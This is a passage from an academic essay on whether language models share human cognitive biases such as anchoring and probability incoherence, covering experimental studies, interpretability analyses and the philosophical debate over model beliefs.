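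Probability theory belongs to the computational level because it specifies which answers are correct, not how to find them. Tversky and Kahneman's proposal that people judge probability by resemblance is about the algorithm. The claim that a machine shares the process behind a human bias is therefore also about the algorithm, and it could be true of a machine without neurons.

### Two clocks

*On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (Guest and Martin, 2023) compares two mantelpiece clocks that look identical and show the same time. One contains clockwork and the other a microchip, so you can't learn what is inside one by opening the other.

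They argue that researchers who compare neural networks with people often commit the fallacy of affirming the consequent. These researchers assume that if a network uses the same process as people, its behaviour will match theirs, and then conclude from matching behaviour that the process is the same. But a different process could produce the same behaviour, just as a street may be wet because someone washed it rather than because it rained.

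Guest and Martin also point out that researchers treat mismatches differently from matches. Changes too small for people to see can make an image network label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon. Researchers usually conclude from this that the network needs different training or a better design, and seldom that it doesn't see as people do.

Few scientists would claim that matching behaviour strictly proves a shared process, though. A match can still be evidence for a shared process if other explanations make the match unlikely, which is how Tversky and Kahneman argued from errors to heuristics. For language models, training on human text is another explanation, and it predicts almost any match with well-known human behaviour.

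### Same function, different mechanism

A bias might not need any particular mechanism. *Varieties of Bias* (Johnson, 2024) defends a functional account, on which a bias is whatever leads a system to favour one conclusion when the evidence is consistent with several. For example, a shaded circle on a page could be a bump lit from above or a hollow lit from below. People see a bump because their visual system assumes that light comes from above.

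Johnson imagines three evaluators who reject Mary's application to study mathematics. Mr T has written books arguing that women are worse than men at abstract thought. Ms O sincerely believes in equality but unconsciously associates women with being bad at mathematics. MatGPT, a computer program, compares applicants with past students who did well, most of whom were men. On Johnson's account, all three have the same bias because each goes from the information that Mary is a woman to the conclusion that she is unsuitable.

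By the same reasoning, a language model could share a bias with people even if it arrives at its answers quite differently. But Johnson's account also covers things that are not cognitive biases, such as the assumption about light, which is usually right and violates no norm. Kelly, who defines bias as departure from a norm, replies in *In Defense of Bias* that many standard cases are not best understood as choices between conclusions that the evidence leaves open.

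Johnson still treats the mechanism as important. A belief about men's essential nature might lead a person to assume that men are dangerous, or their perception might have picked up a statistical association from films and news. Argument might weaken the belief, while weakening the association would take repeated exposure to counterexamples. The bias has the same input and output in both cases, yet a remedy for one could leave the other intact. Function may be enough to classify a bias, but predicting what will reduce it requires knowing the process.

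### Probabilities pulled towards one half

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, looked for clues to the process in how a model's probabilities fail to fit together. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two sizes of Llama 2, all now several generations old. They asked about 24 pairs of events, such as icy and snowy weather on a random day in England in 2025. In separate prompts, they asked for the probability of each event and of various combinations, then combined the answers into sums like these:

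P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) + P(A and B) − P(A or B)

If the probabilities are coherent, every such sum is zero. The first type has as many positive terms as negative ones, the second has one extra positive term, and the third has two extra. People's sums average about zero for the first type, more than zero for the second, and about twice as far above zero for the third. All four models showed a similar pattern, and the larger model in each family had sums closer to zero.

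One explanation for the human pattern is the Bayesian Sampler, a theory that Zhu proposed with Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater in 2020. In this theory, a person judges how likely snow is by recalling or imagining N days and counting the number, x, on which it snows. A small sample is unreliable, since snow on none of ten days doesn't make snow impossible. The person therefore combines the count with a prior, an expectation held before looking at the sample. The prior works like 2β additional days, half of them with snow:

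estimate = (x + β) / (N + 2β)

If θ is the underlying probability of snow, x is Nθ on average, so

average estimate = [N / (N + 2β)] × θ + β / (N + 2β)

In the second of the three sums, the parts containing θ cancel out because the underlying probabilities are coherent. The constant β/(N + 2β) appears twice with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so one remains. A sum with two more positive terms than negative ones leaves two of these constants, and a sum with equal numbers of each leaves none.

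With N = 10 and β = 1, the excess is 1/12, or about 0.083. For example, suppose the underlying probabilities are 0.5 for A, 0.2 for "B and not A" and 0.7 for "A or B". The average estimates are then 6/12, 3/12 and 8/12, so the excess is 6/12 + 3/12 − 8/12 = 1/12. The estimate for A stays at one half, but the other two move towards one half, so the first two estimates no longer sum to the third.

A rival theory, probability theory plus noise, explains the same pattern without a prior. Fintan Costello and Paul Watts proposed in 2014 that people count remembered cases but misread some of them. If the chance of misreading a case is d, the average estimate is

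(1 − d) × θ + d × (1 − θ) = (1 − 2d) × θ + d

and a sum with one extra positive term comes out at d. When d is 1/12, this gives exactly the same average as the Bayesian Sampler with N = 10 and β = 1, for every event. In the Bayesian Sampler, the incoherence is a side effect of a sensible correction for small samples. In the noise theory, it comes from a fault in reading memory. Average judgements alone cannot decide between them.

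### Why asking again helps

An agent that estimates nothing can produce the same pattern. If it answers 0.5 to every question, a balanced sum gives 0, a sum with one extra positive term gives 0.5 and a sum with two gives 1. These are also the Bayesian Sampler's predictions when N is zero, because an agent without a sample has only its prior.

The people and models in these studies did not give the same answer to every question, but an agent that did so only some of the time would be harder to detect. If an agent gives the right probability, θ, five times in six and otherwise says 0.5, its average answer is 5/6 × θ + 1/12. This is again the same as the average answer of the Bayesian Sampler with N = 10 and β = 1.

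Repeating the question can expose this agent. When the right probability is 0.5, its answers never vary, and they vary most when the right probability is near 0 or 1. The Bayesian Sampler predicts the reverse, because samples differ most from one another when an event is about as likely as not. The variance of its estimates is

N × θ × (1 − θ) / (N + 2β)²

which is largest at θ = 0.5 and zero at either end. On a graph of variance against average judgement, this makes an upside-down U. People's repeated judgements have this shape, and so did the models' when Zhu and Griffiths asked each question five times at a temperature of 1.

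The noise theory also predicts an upside-down U, so the shape did not decide between the two theories. Almost any process would produce part of it, because answers that average close to 0 or 1 on a 0-to-1 scale have little room to vary. The theories differ near the ends of the scale. For an impossible event, the Bayesian Sampler finds zero cases in every sample, so it always answers 1/12. The noise theory, with d at 1/12 and ten cases, gives the same average but a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, because the number of misread cases changes each time. To measure this difference, researchers would need to repeat questions about near-impossible events many times, because a variance calculated from five answers is often wrong by half or more.

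Zhu and Griffiths favour the Bayesian Sampler on theoretical grounds. They describe a network that predicts the next token as if it first inferred the hidden facts behind the text, θ, and then predicted from them:

p(next token | text) = ∫ p(next token | θ) p(θ | text) dθ

Every prediction here depends on a prior over θ, as in the Bayesian Sampler. The paper acknowledges that this equation relies on an assumption, roughly that the order of observations doesn't matter, which may not strictly hold for tokens. The paper also assumes that the network reports θ truthfully. Even if both assumptions are right, the equation explains the network's predictions at Marr's computational level. It describes what the predictions amount to, but does not show that the network draws samples or counts anything.

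The simplest version of either theory also fails to explain the Linda problem. If an agent takes independent samples of the same size for "bank teller" and "feminist bank teller", it will give the second a higher probability less than half the time, whereas 85 percent of the students judged it more probable. The Bayesian Sampler can produce a stronger effect if people take fewer samples for the more complicated statement. For example, if they judge a 5 percent chance of a bank teller from ten samples and a 4.5 percent chance of a feminist bank teller from four, their average estimates are 12.5 and about 19.7 percent. This would be a very different process from judging by resemblance, though it wouldn't explain why the students' probability rankings matched other students' similarity rankings so closely.

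It is also unclear whether either theory fits current models, since Potash found that their remaining errors of coherence mostly have no common direction.

### How people anchor

Psychologists have more direct evidence about the process behind anchoring. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich asked people questions such as when George Washington was first elected president, then asked how they reached their answers. People often reported starting from a date they knew, such as 1776, and moving away from it. They rarely reported doing so when the experimenter had supplied the anchor.

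Epley and Gilovich then tried to interfere with the process. People who nodded while answering, a movement associated with agreement, stopped closer to their own starting points than people who shook their heads. Drinking alcohol or having to keep something else in mind also made people stop closer to their starting points. Paying people for accuracy moved them further from anchors they had thought of themselves, but not from anchors the experimenter gave them.

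These results suggest that people adjust step by step from anchors they come up with themselves, but that an arbitrary number from a wheel of fortune affects their estimates through a different process. According to one account, by the psychologists Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler, comparing a quantity with an anchor brings to mind facts that fit the anchor. Someone who has just considered whether African countries make up 65 percent of the United Nations would more easily think of African members.

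Falk Lieder and colleagues challenged this division in 2018. They had people make numerical estimates under different penalties for delay and for error. People moved further from the anchor when the penalty for error was higher and less far when the penalty for delay was higher, whether the anchor was their own or the experimenter's. The researchers took this as support for resource-rational adjustment, the process that explains why someone might stop short of the right date for Washington. Human anchoring may therefore involve one process or two, which complicates any claim that a machine anchors by the same process as humans.

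### Tracing an irrelevant number through a network

Researchers can inspect and alter every calculation in a language model that they run themselves. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, 2026) used this access to find where an anchor has its effect. They took 100 factual questions with numerical answers from a collection of anchoring studies and gave each nine answer options, including the correct value, a low anchor and a high anchor. In one question, the correct answer was 27 days and the anchors were 15 and 49 days.

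Before the question, the prompt mentioned a slot machine showing one of the two anchors. A matching control prompt had a string of Xs, equally long in tokens, where the number would be. Owusu and colleagues compared the network's raw scores for two of the options:

m = score of the correct option − score of the anchor option

If the anchor lowers m, the anchor option's score has risen relative to the correct option's. The scores are logarithmic, so a drop of 1 in m multiplies the odds of the correct option over the anchor option by about 0.37.

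They tested Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and an instruction-tuned version of each. The table shows how far the average answer moved, as a percentage of the range of options, and how much m changed.

| Model | Shift in answer, low anchor | Shift in answer, high anchor | Change in m, low anchor | Change in m, high anchor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | −11.2% | +13.4% | −1.28 | −2.29 |
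| Qwen, instruction-tuned | −14.1% | +20.2% | −3.69 | −7.10 |
| Llama | −3.5% | +4.2% | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | −6.3% | +2.3% | −0.78 | −1.41 |

All four models moved towards the anchor, and the Qwen models moved much further. The change in m only roughly tracked the shift in the answer. Across questions, the correlation between the two ranged from 0.75 for Llama with high anchors to 0.18 for its instruction-tuned version, so the results for m are weaker evidence about anchoring in the instruction-tuned model.

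Owusu and colleagues then treated each network as a map of components and connections. The components are attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and blocks that transform the information at each token. They ranked the connections by how much each changed when the anchor appeared and how strongly that change affected m. To check the ranking, they ran the control prompt but replaced the signals in all the other connections with those from the anchored prompt. They scored the result by

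faithfulness = (m with the chosen connections kept − m with none kept) / (m in the control − m with none kept)

Suppose m is 3 in the control, 1 with no connections kept, and 2.8 with the chosen connections kept. The faithfulness is then 0.9, so the chosen connections account for most of the anchor's effect on m.

Averaged over selections of different sizes, the best method of ranking connections scored between 0.92 and 0.97 in the four models, while the methods that ranked whole components scored at most 0.71. The effect therefore seems to depend on particular connections and is harder to attribute to a few "biased" components.

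The models processed low and high anchors through much the same routes. In each model, about two thirds of the top 5 percent of connections were the same for both, and connections chosen using low anchors worked almost as well for high ones. Instruction tuning changed the routes more than switching between low and high anchors did. When Owusu and colleagues kept only the top 5 percent of connections in the original Qwen, faithfulness for low anchors was 0.92 with that model's own ranking of connections, but 0.29 with the ranking from its instruction-tuned version.

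The effect was also concentrated mostly in the earlier layers of the Llama models, but mostly in the middle and later layers of the Qwen models. So two machines can share a human-like bias that arises in different parts of each. They may still use the same algorithm, just as two cash registers can follow the same steps with their parts arranged differently.

We also can't tell from the routes what the network does with the number. The anchor was one of the options, so m would drop and the average answer would shift even if the network simply tended to pick a number it had just seen. People typically instead give an estimate partway between the anchor and what they would otherwise have said. Owusu and colleagues acknowledge that m does not capture the whole change in a model's answers. One could distinguish copying from a shifted estimate by leaving the anchor out of the options and checking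 whether the neighbouring values become more likely.

The number of options also mattered. The instruction-tuned Qwen moved towards both anchors on 66 percent of the questions when there were nine options, but on 2 percent when there were two. With two options, it moved away from both anchors on average. A theory of the process would have to explain this reversal, and it would be worth checking whether people show it too.

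### When measures of the inside mislead

A measure can seem to explain a bias when it measures something else. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) tested six small models, the largest being Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Valencia-Clavijo calculated the probability each model assigned to every answer from 0 to 100 percent, on questions such as what percentage of UN member countries are in Asia. Raising the anchor from 10 to 65 typically raised the expected answer by about 7 points, compared with 20 for people in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. He cautions against reading much into this comparison, because the human figure comes from a single question.

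He also measured how much the anchor contributed to the answers. He divided the prompt into four parts, ran all 16 combinations, and averaged the effect of adding the anchor. The anchor's contribution often did not rise when the expected answer did, and in GPT-Neo it usually fell.

This mismatch arises because the contribution is an equally weighted average over all 101 possible answers. An anchor that makes high answers more likely and low answers less likely can leave that average unchanged, even when it shifts the model's estimate considerably. The measure shows how the anchor affects percentages in general, regardless of the direction in which it shifts the estimate. Valencia-Clavijo does not claim to have found the mechanism.

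*CogBias* trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5, in versions with about 70 billion parameters, to distinguish prompts that encouraged a bias from prompts that discouraged it. At first the classifiers were over 99 percent accurate, but only because the discouraging prompts contained an extra instruction. After the researchers gave both sets of prompts guidance in the same form, accuracy was still about 98 percent.

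Even in the second design, the classifier may be detecting which advice the prompt gave, whether or not the model followed it. One set of prompts told the model that heuristics usually give reasonable answers, and the other told it that they can cause systematic errors. A classifier trained on one model also performed at chance on the other model.

The researchers next tried to change the behaviour. They took the average difference in activity between the two sets of prompts, v, and subtracted a multiple of it from the network's activity h as the model answered:

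h′ = h − αv

At the best settings, this reduced the share of biased answers by 26 to 32 percent, but the control tests weaken the evidence that v carries the bias. Subtracting a random direction also reduced bias, and the learned directions did only 1.6 percent better. Directions learned from one family of biases worked about as well on the others. In Qwen, reducing judgement biases also lowered performance on unrelated tests by 19 percentage points on average. Disturbing the network may therefore make many of its response patterns less regular, in which case a lower bias score is poor evidence about what caused the bias.

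### An error that people do not share

Most bias tests for models began as tests for people. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, argue that such tests tend to find what models and people have in common and miss errors peculiar to models. They started instead from the task the network was trained to do, predicting text. They predicted that a model would do better when the correct answer was likely text, even on tasks where likelihood should make no difference.

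One task used a simple cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding it takes the same steps for any message, but GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and only 13 percent when it was an unlikely one. It reversed lists of words correctly 97 percent of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53 percent when it was not.

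GPT-4 also did better on common versions of a task. It could decode a sentence in which each letter had been shifted by 13 places, a cipher that is over 100 times more common online than a shift of 12. When the shift was 12, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

A prior can explain this kind of mistake. Suppose the coded letters, as far as the network can decode them, favour the correct sentence over a wrong one by 20 to 1, but the wrong sentence is 100 times more likely as English. The wrong sentence is then favoured overall by 5 to 1. The Bayesian Sampler also explains errors by a prior that pulls answers away from the evidence. So one computational-level description can cover both a human bias and an error that looks quite unlike a human one.

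People sometimes see the text they expect instead of the text in front of them, as when they overlook a typing error in their own writing. But someone decoding a message letter by letter with a pencil is very unlikely to produce a sentence about the apocalypse by mistake. GPT-4's error is therefore good evidence that it was not decoding letter by letter. It is much weaker evidence about how GPT-4 anchors, because a system can share one process with people without sharing another.

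Training for reasoning weakened the effect but did not remove it. A follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), repeated many of the tests on OpenAI's o1, one of the first models trained this way. The model did much better than earlier ones, but it was still more accurate when the answer was likely text, and it used fewer reasoning tokens in those cases.

*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) uses ciphers to isolate a model's prior. The coded messages are random strings of letters, so nothing in them favours one shift over another. If a model repeatedly chooses a shift of 13, the preference must come from the model.

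### Tests that could tell processes apart

Data that agree with a claim are poor evidence for it if the test had little chance of showing the claim to be false. The philosopher Deborah Mayo explains this requirement, which applies to all these studies, in *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues apply it to comparisons between people and neural networks. They recommend changing something that should affect people and machines differently if their processes differ.

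In one experiment, people and networks learned to classify objects whose parts were arranged in a certain way, such as one part above another. Both seemed to have learned the categories. When the experimenters swapped the parts' positions, people changed their classifications and the networks did not, because people had learned the arrangement and the networks had learned the parts.

Bowers gives a second example in a comment on Mayo's article. Centaur, a language model trained on people's answers in psychology experiments, predicted behaviour better than existing cognitive models in 159 of 160 experiments. But in a test of short-term memory, it could often repeat 256 digits, while people manage about seven. A journal editor replied that nobody should expect Centaur to match people in extreme situations. That may be fair if Centaur is only a tool for prediction, but it doesn't defend the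 claim that Centaur remembers as people do very well, because the limit of about seven digits is among the best-known facts about human memory.

The same approach would work for anchoring. People move further from an anchor when the penalty for errors is higher, and less far when the penalty for taking time is higher. If a model also adjusts step by step, cutting its reasoning short should leave its answers closer to the anchor. Kraishan found that longer reasoning did not reliably reduce anchoring, which is some evidence against step-by-step adjustment, though the models he tested reasoned only briefly.

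Researchers can also compare errors item by item. Two students who both score 80 percent on a test may have missed entirely different questions. Robert Geirhos and colleagues proposed a measure of this in 2020, which they call error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement between two agents is the share of items that both get right or both get wrong. If each is right 80 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated, they should agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent of items. If they agree on 84 percent instead, κ is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A κ of 0 means they agree no more than chance would produce, and a κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same items.

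Geirhos and colleagues measured how often people and image-recognition networks fail on the same pictures. Networks tended to share errors with other networks, as people did with other people. But the overlap between networks and people was little more than expected by chance, even where their overall accuracy was similar.

For anchoring, researchers could compare how far each question's anchor moves people and models. Owusu and colleagues took their questions from a collection that includes people's estimates from 96 studies, so much of the human data already exists. Even a close match might not mean that people and models share a process, because some questions are hard whatever the process, and a model may have read about how people answer the famous ones. New questions of similar difficulty would reduce both problems.

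The most direct evidence would come from intervening on the process. Psychologists have to do this indirectly in people, using means such as alcohol, distraction or time pressure, but researchers can change a model's calculation itself. They then need to compare the result with the effect of an equally large random change, as *CogBias* did.

An intervention is informative only if its effects would differ under different theories. If a network starts from the anchor and adjusts over successive layers, an estimate read out from the early layers should be close to the anchor, and skipping some of the later adjustments should leave the final answer closer to it. If the network instead copies the anchor into its answer late, the early estimate should be unaffected by the anchor, and blocking that step should remove the bias. Only the first result would resemble what Epley and Gilovich found when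 they made it harder for people to keep adjusting.

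## Can something be biased without beliefs or preferences?

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. The students who thought Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller had two credences that together violated the laws of probability. A language model that gives the same answer may have no credences, in which case it is unclear what its error is.

### The sceptic's argument

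A sceptic can accept all the experimental results on language models and still deny that any of them shows a cognitive bias, because incoherence is a conflict between credences and a framing effect is a reversal of preference. A system without credences or preferences can produce the text that a biased person would write, but it can't be biased itself, just as a book containing the sentence "After five heads, tails is due" doesn't commit the gambler's fallacy.

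*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* supports an even stronger version by arguing that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. If so, a model that prints a higher probability for "feminist bank teller" than for "bank teller" has made no claim about Linda, and its two answers can't contradict each other. Any biased judgement would be the reader's. The paper accepts that readers can still gain knowledge from such text.

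The sceptic can also argue that the more biases researchers find in a model, the weaker the case for saying that it judges anything. We often explain a person's answer to a question by a belief that the person already had. But if a model's answer changes with a misspelling or the order of the options, the model may have had no settled state for the answer to express.

### Bias in outputs and processes

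But things other than credences can be incoherent. A bookmaker who priced a "bank teller" ticket at $10 and a "feminist bank teller" ticket at $20 would be open to a Dutch book even if a faulty program had set the prices and nobody believed they were right.

*Cognitive bias in large language models* borrows a distinction from the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson between a "bias-output", such as a biased judgement, and a "bias-construct", the state or process that produces it. A bias-construct need not be a belief. A hiker who knows that fog makes hills look farther away may still see them as too far away, so the error comes from her visual system, not her beliefs. Readers who think models only simulate reasoning can take the claim that a model is biased to be about its outputs alone. Together with the surrogate account, the distinction lets researchers call a model biased without first deciding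 whether it has a mind.

The same reply applies to framing effects. If a model's advice on the disease problem changes with the wording, no single set of values supports both recommendations, whether or not the model has values of its own.

The sceptic can answer that the prices are faulty only because the bookmaker trades at them, so the fault is the bookmaker's. This objection limits what biased outputs can show. They matter to anyone who relies on the model, but they don't show how it judges, as Tversky and Kahneman claimed in 1974 that people's errors do. That claim could hold for a machine only if something inside it makes judgements.

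### Do errors or training rule out a mind?

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine two common arguments that language models have no mental states. One is based on the models' failures. A model with a given ability should succeed at any task for which that ability is enough, so each failure at such a task makes it less likely that the model has the ability. They compare such a model to a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor should suspect that the student has memorised the answers.

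Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a failure is strong evidence against an ability only if nothing else explains the failure equally well. A model that miscounts the letter r in "strawberry" may have received the word as three tokens, without direct access to the letters. Similarly, psychologists do not conclude from the conjunction fallacy that people cannot judge conjunctions. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people often answer "two" without noticing that it was Noah's ark, but nobody infers that they have no beliefs about the Bible.

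Language models make a comparable mistake with an old riddle about a boy whose father dies in a car crash and whose surgeon then says, "that boy is my son". The stock answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models have given that answer even when the riddle said the mother had died. Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that the models match the question to a learned answer too quickly, as people do with the Moses question, though they accept that people may be less likely to fall for this riddle.

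They also acknowledge that the term "cognitive bias" may assume what the sceptic denies, and offer to replace it with unexpected but systematic deviations from optimal performance. This description is enough for comparing the errors of people and models, but it gives the sceptic no reason to accept that models have beliefs.

The other argument is that training to predict text fully explains a model's output, so there is no need to mention beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this works only if the two explanations compete and the one without beliefs is better. An explanation of someone's behaviour in terms of neurons does not obviously compete with one in terms of beliefs. Predicting the last word of a logical argument may itself require reasoning. "It predicts the next token" would also fit any output, so we can't use it to work out which outputs to expect. In *The Philosophy of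 Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe a closely related mistake, the "redescription fallacy", which is to infer from the pretraining objective that predicting tokens is all a model does.

An explanation based on training text does sometimes compete with one based on mental states. Text in which people describe their feelings plausibly explains why a model describes feelings, even if it has none. Similarly, text in which people say how sure they are could explain why a model writes that it is 75 percent sure. The argument is therefore stronger against taking a model's stated confidence at face value than against attributing beliefs to it in general.

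Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that it can be reasonable to attribute beliefs to a model on an undemanding account of belief. On the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account, for example, a belief is an internal state that has a content and plays the causal role we expect of beliefs. Researchers would still have to find such states in the model.

### Three candidates for a credence

Keeling and Street (2024) argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that researchers who attribute confidence to models usually mean it literally, as a real state that helps to cause the model's answers. Many economists instead treat credences only as a summary of an agent's choices. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, we can represent the agent as maximising expected utility with a unique set of credences. But biased choices can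 break those conditions, and then the theorem gives us no credences to assess for bias. The literal notion is therefore more useful for studying bias.

Three quantities could serve as a model's credence: the confidence level written in its output, the probability it assigns to an answer, and a value read from its internal states.

The easiest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a number. If we ask how confident it is that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, it might write "75%". But the software draws that number at random from several the model might have given, and the model may only be imitating how a confident person talks.

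The answer probability is the probability the network gives to an answer when asked a yes-or-no question. Suppose it gives 50 percent to "Yes", 10 percent to other ways of agreeing, such as "Sure", 20 percent to "No", 12 percent to "Probably" and 8 percent to irrelevant words. We could take its credence to be the 50 percent for "Yes", count every way of agreeing, which gives 60 percent, or ignore everything except agreement and denial, which gives 60/80, or 75 percent. Keeling and Street reject all three rules. The last one leaves out "Probably", which also expresses a degree of belief, and there is no obvious way to combine its 12 percent with the 50 percent for "Yes". The probabilities can also change when the question begins "Is it true that".

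Some researchers instead ask the question many times and count the answers, but the result depends on the sampling temperature. If the only answers are "Yes" and "No", and "Yes" comes up 75 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, it will come up 90 percent of the time at 0.5 and about 63 percent at 2. Keeling and Street suggest that 1 is the least arbitrary setting, because developers typically use it in training. But they know of no mechanism that would make the frequency of an answer match a credence. A network could also answer "Yes" 75 percent of the time because 75 percent of the people in its training text did.

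A model's stated answer can differ from the one its probabilities imply. Millière and Rathkopf describe a test by Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank, who asked models which of two sentences was better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". They also compared the probabilities the models gave each sentence. The two methods gave different results, and the probabilities were often the better guide to grammar.

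### Looking for beliefs inside the network

Researchers train a probe, a small separate program, to predict whether a sentence is true from a model's internal activity as it processes the sentence. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for deciding whether a probe has found something like a belief.

First, the truth values that a probe reads from the model should be accurate, meaning mostly right on plain facts that the model has had every chance to learn. They should also be coherent, so "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" should get opposite values. They should be uniform, meaning that the same probe works for sentences about cities, numbers and people. Finally, the model must use these values, so if researchers change one from true to false, the model's answers should change to match.

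A probe can be accurate for the wrong reason. One probe, trained on sentences without negations, was over 80 percent accurate on common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein tested it on sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent. The probe had apparently learned some other property that correlated with truth in simple positive sentences.

Requiring beliefs to be coherent creates a problem for research on bias. If researchers count an internal value as a belief only when it is coherent, they can't then report its coherence as a discovery about the model. Some methods train the probe to give coherent values. Herrmann and Levinstein treat coherence as a matter of degree, and point out that people's beliefs are not perfectly coherent either. It would be safer to choose a probe using some sentences and test its coherence on others, such as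 new conjunction problems.

An internal value could also help locate an error. Suppose a model answers that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, but a probe that meets the other standards finds a higher internal value for "bank teller". The error may then arise between the model's assessment and its answer. If the probe shows the same error, and correcting the internal value also corrects the answer, the assessment itself was probably wrong.

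### Coherent by one measure and incoherent by another

A model can have coherent answer probabilities but state incoherent numbers. Goldstein gives an example in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, adapted here to two football teams, only one of which can win the league. The model is unsure which of three forecasts is right.

| Forecast | Weight the model gives it | Reds win | Blues win | Reds or Blues win |
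| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each forecast is coherent. If we ask for the Reds' chance and the software always takes the most probable answer, the model writes 30 percent, because that answer has a weight of 0.4 and the others have 0.3 each. For the Blues it writes 40 percent. But if we ask for the chance that either team wins, the second and third forecasts both give 30 percent, so that answer has a combined weight of 0.6. The model therefore answers 30, 40 and 30 percent, when the last should be 70, the sum of the first two.

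Now suppose we ask whether the Reds will win, yes or no, and the network weights all three forecasts to get its probability for "yes":

0.4 × 30% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% = 21%

The same calculation gives 25 percent for the Blues and 46 percent for either team. These probabilities are coherent, though they come from the same model.

Someone who used the stated numbers to price tickets that pay $100 would spend a total of $70 on one ticket for each team, and receive $30 for selling a ticket that pays if either team wins. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so the person loses $40.

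Goldstein argues that language models can never avoid this problem, because choosing the most likely statement of a probability is a different task from working out the probability. The argument depends on the assumptions that no single forecast has a weight of more than one half and that the weights carry over directly to the numbers the model might write. Developers could train a model to state the weighted average instead, since a scoring rule that rewards accuracy would score 21, 25 and 46 higher than the numbers in the example. Incoherence may be hard to eliminate, but it can be small. In Potash's tests, two current models' direct answers differed from those implied by their other answers by less than two percentage points on average.

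### How wrong can a believer be?

Interpretationism is the view that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that make sense as rational given them. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that to understand a speaker of an unknown language, we would have to begin by assuming that the speaker is mostly right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. Otherwise we could never connect the words to the world. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Daniel Dennett as saying that anything whose behaviour we can predict well by treating it as a rational agent is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

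In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) apply this view to language models. A library passes on what other people wrote, and much of a model's text could get its meaning in the same way. But models can also invent names, such as a name for part of a picture they have drawn with keyboard characters. Such a name can't inherit its reference from the training text, so it seems to require an intention to refer to something. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that if beliefs and intentions give the most workable explanation of a model's behaviour, we can say that the model has them. This challenges the claim that models lack the intentions that meaning requires.

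Interpretationism makes bias harder to attribute, though. If having beliefs requires being largely rational, each bias we attribute to a model weakens our reason for attributing beliefs to it. A model with too many biases would not count as having beliefs at all, so its errors could not be biases in what it believes.

Two examples suggest that attributing a bias is worthwhile as long as the belief and the bias together predict answers we haven't yet seen. Ann says there is a 30 percent chance of rain and a 35 percent chance of rain with wind. She usually leaves her umbrella at home when she gives a low chance of rain, and she makes the same kind of mistake about football. Saying that she thinks rain is unlikely and is prone to the conjunction fallacy helps us predict what she will say and do next. Bert puts the chance of rain at 30 percent when we ask him in the kitchen, 90 percent in the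 garden and 5 percent by letter, and whether he takes an umbrella doesn't fit any of these answers. We could say that he has a credence of 30 percent, a garden bias and a letter bias, but this would only repeat his answers without predicting new ones.

By this test, current models differ. Potash's figure for rewording noise was 0.16 log-odds for GPT-6.1 Sol, enough to turn 50 percent into 54, and 0.64 for Claude Haiku 5.5, enough to turn 50 percent into 65. We could still say that Haiku thinks an event very unlikely, but not that it has a credence of exactly 50 percent. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) had a similar concern about earlier models. According to Millière and Buckner, Goldstein and Levinstein found good evidence that models represent the world internally, but doubted that models have stable beliefs because their answers varied with the prompt.

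The philosopher David Lewis proposed a version of the principle of charity that allows for more error, in which we should attribute to others even the mistakes we would have made with their evidence and training. Lewis's rule seems to favour attributing human biases to a model that learned from human writing. But nobody knows what mistakes a person would make after learning to predict trillions of words, so the rule gives less guidance for machines than for people.

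### Preferences that go round in a circle

Goldstein makes a similar argument about preferences. Suppose a model is unsure how to rank three actions. It gives a weight of 0.4 to the order A, B, C and 0.2 to each of the orders B, C, A; C, A, B; and C, B, A. Asked to choose between A and B, it picks A, because the orders that rank A above B have a total weight of 0.6. For the same reason, it picks B over C and C over A. Each order is consistent, but the choices form a cycle, as a committee's majority votes can. Someone could charge the model a small fee for each swap and return it to the option it started with, with less money.

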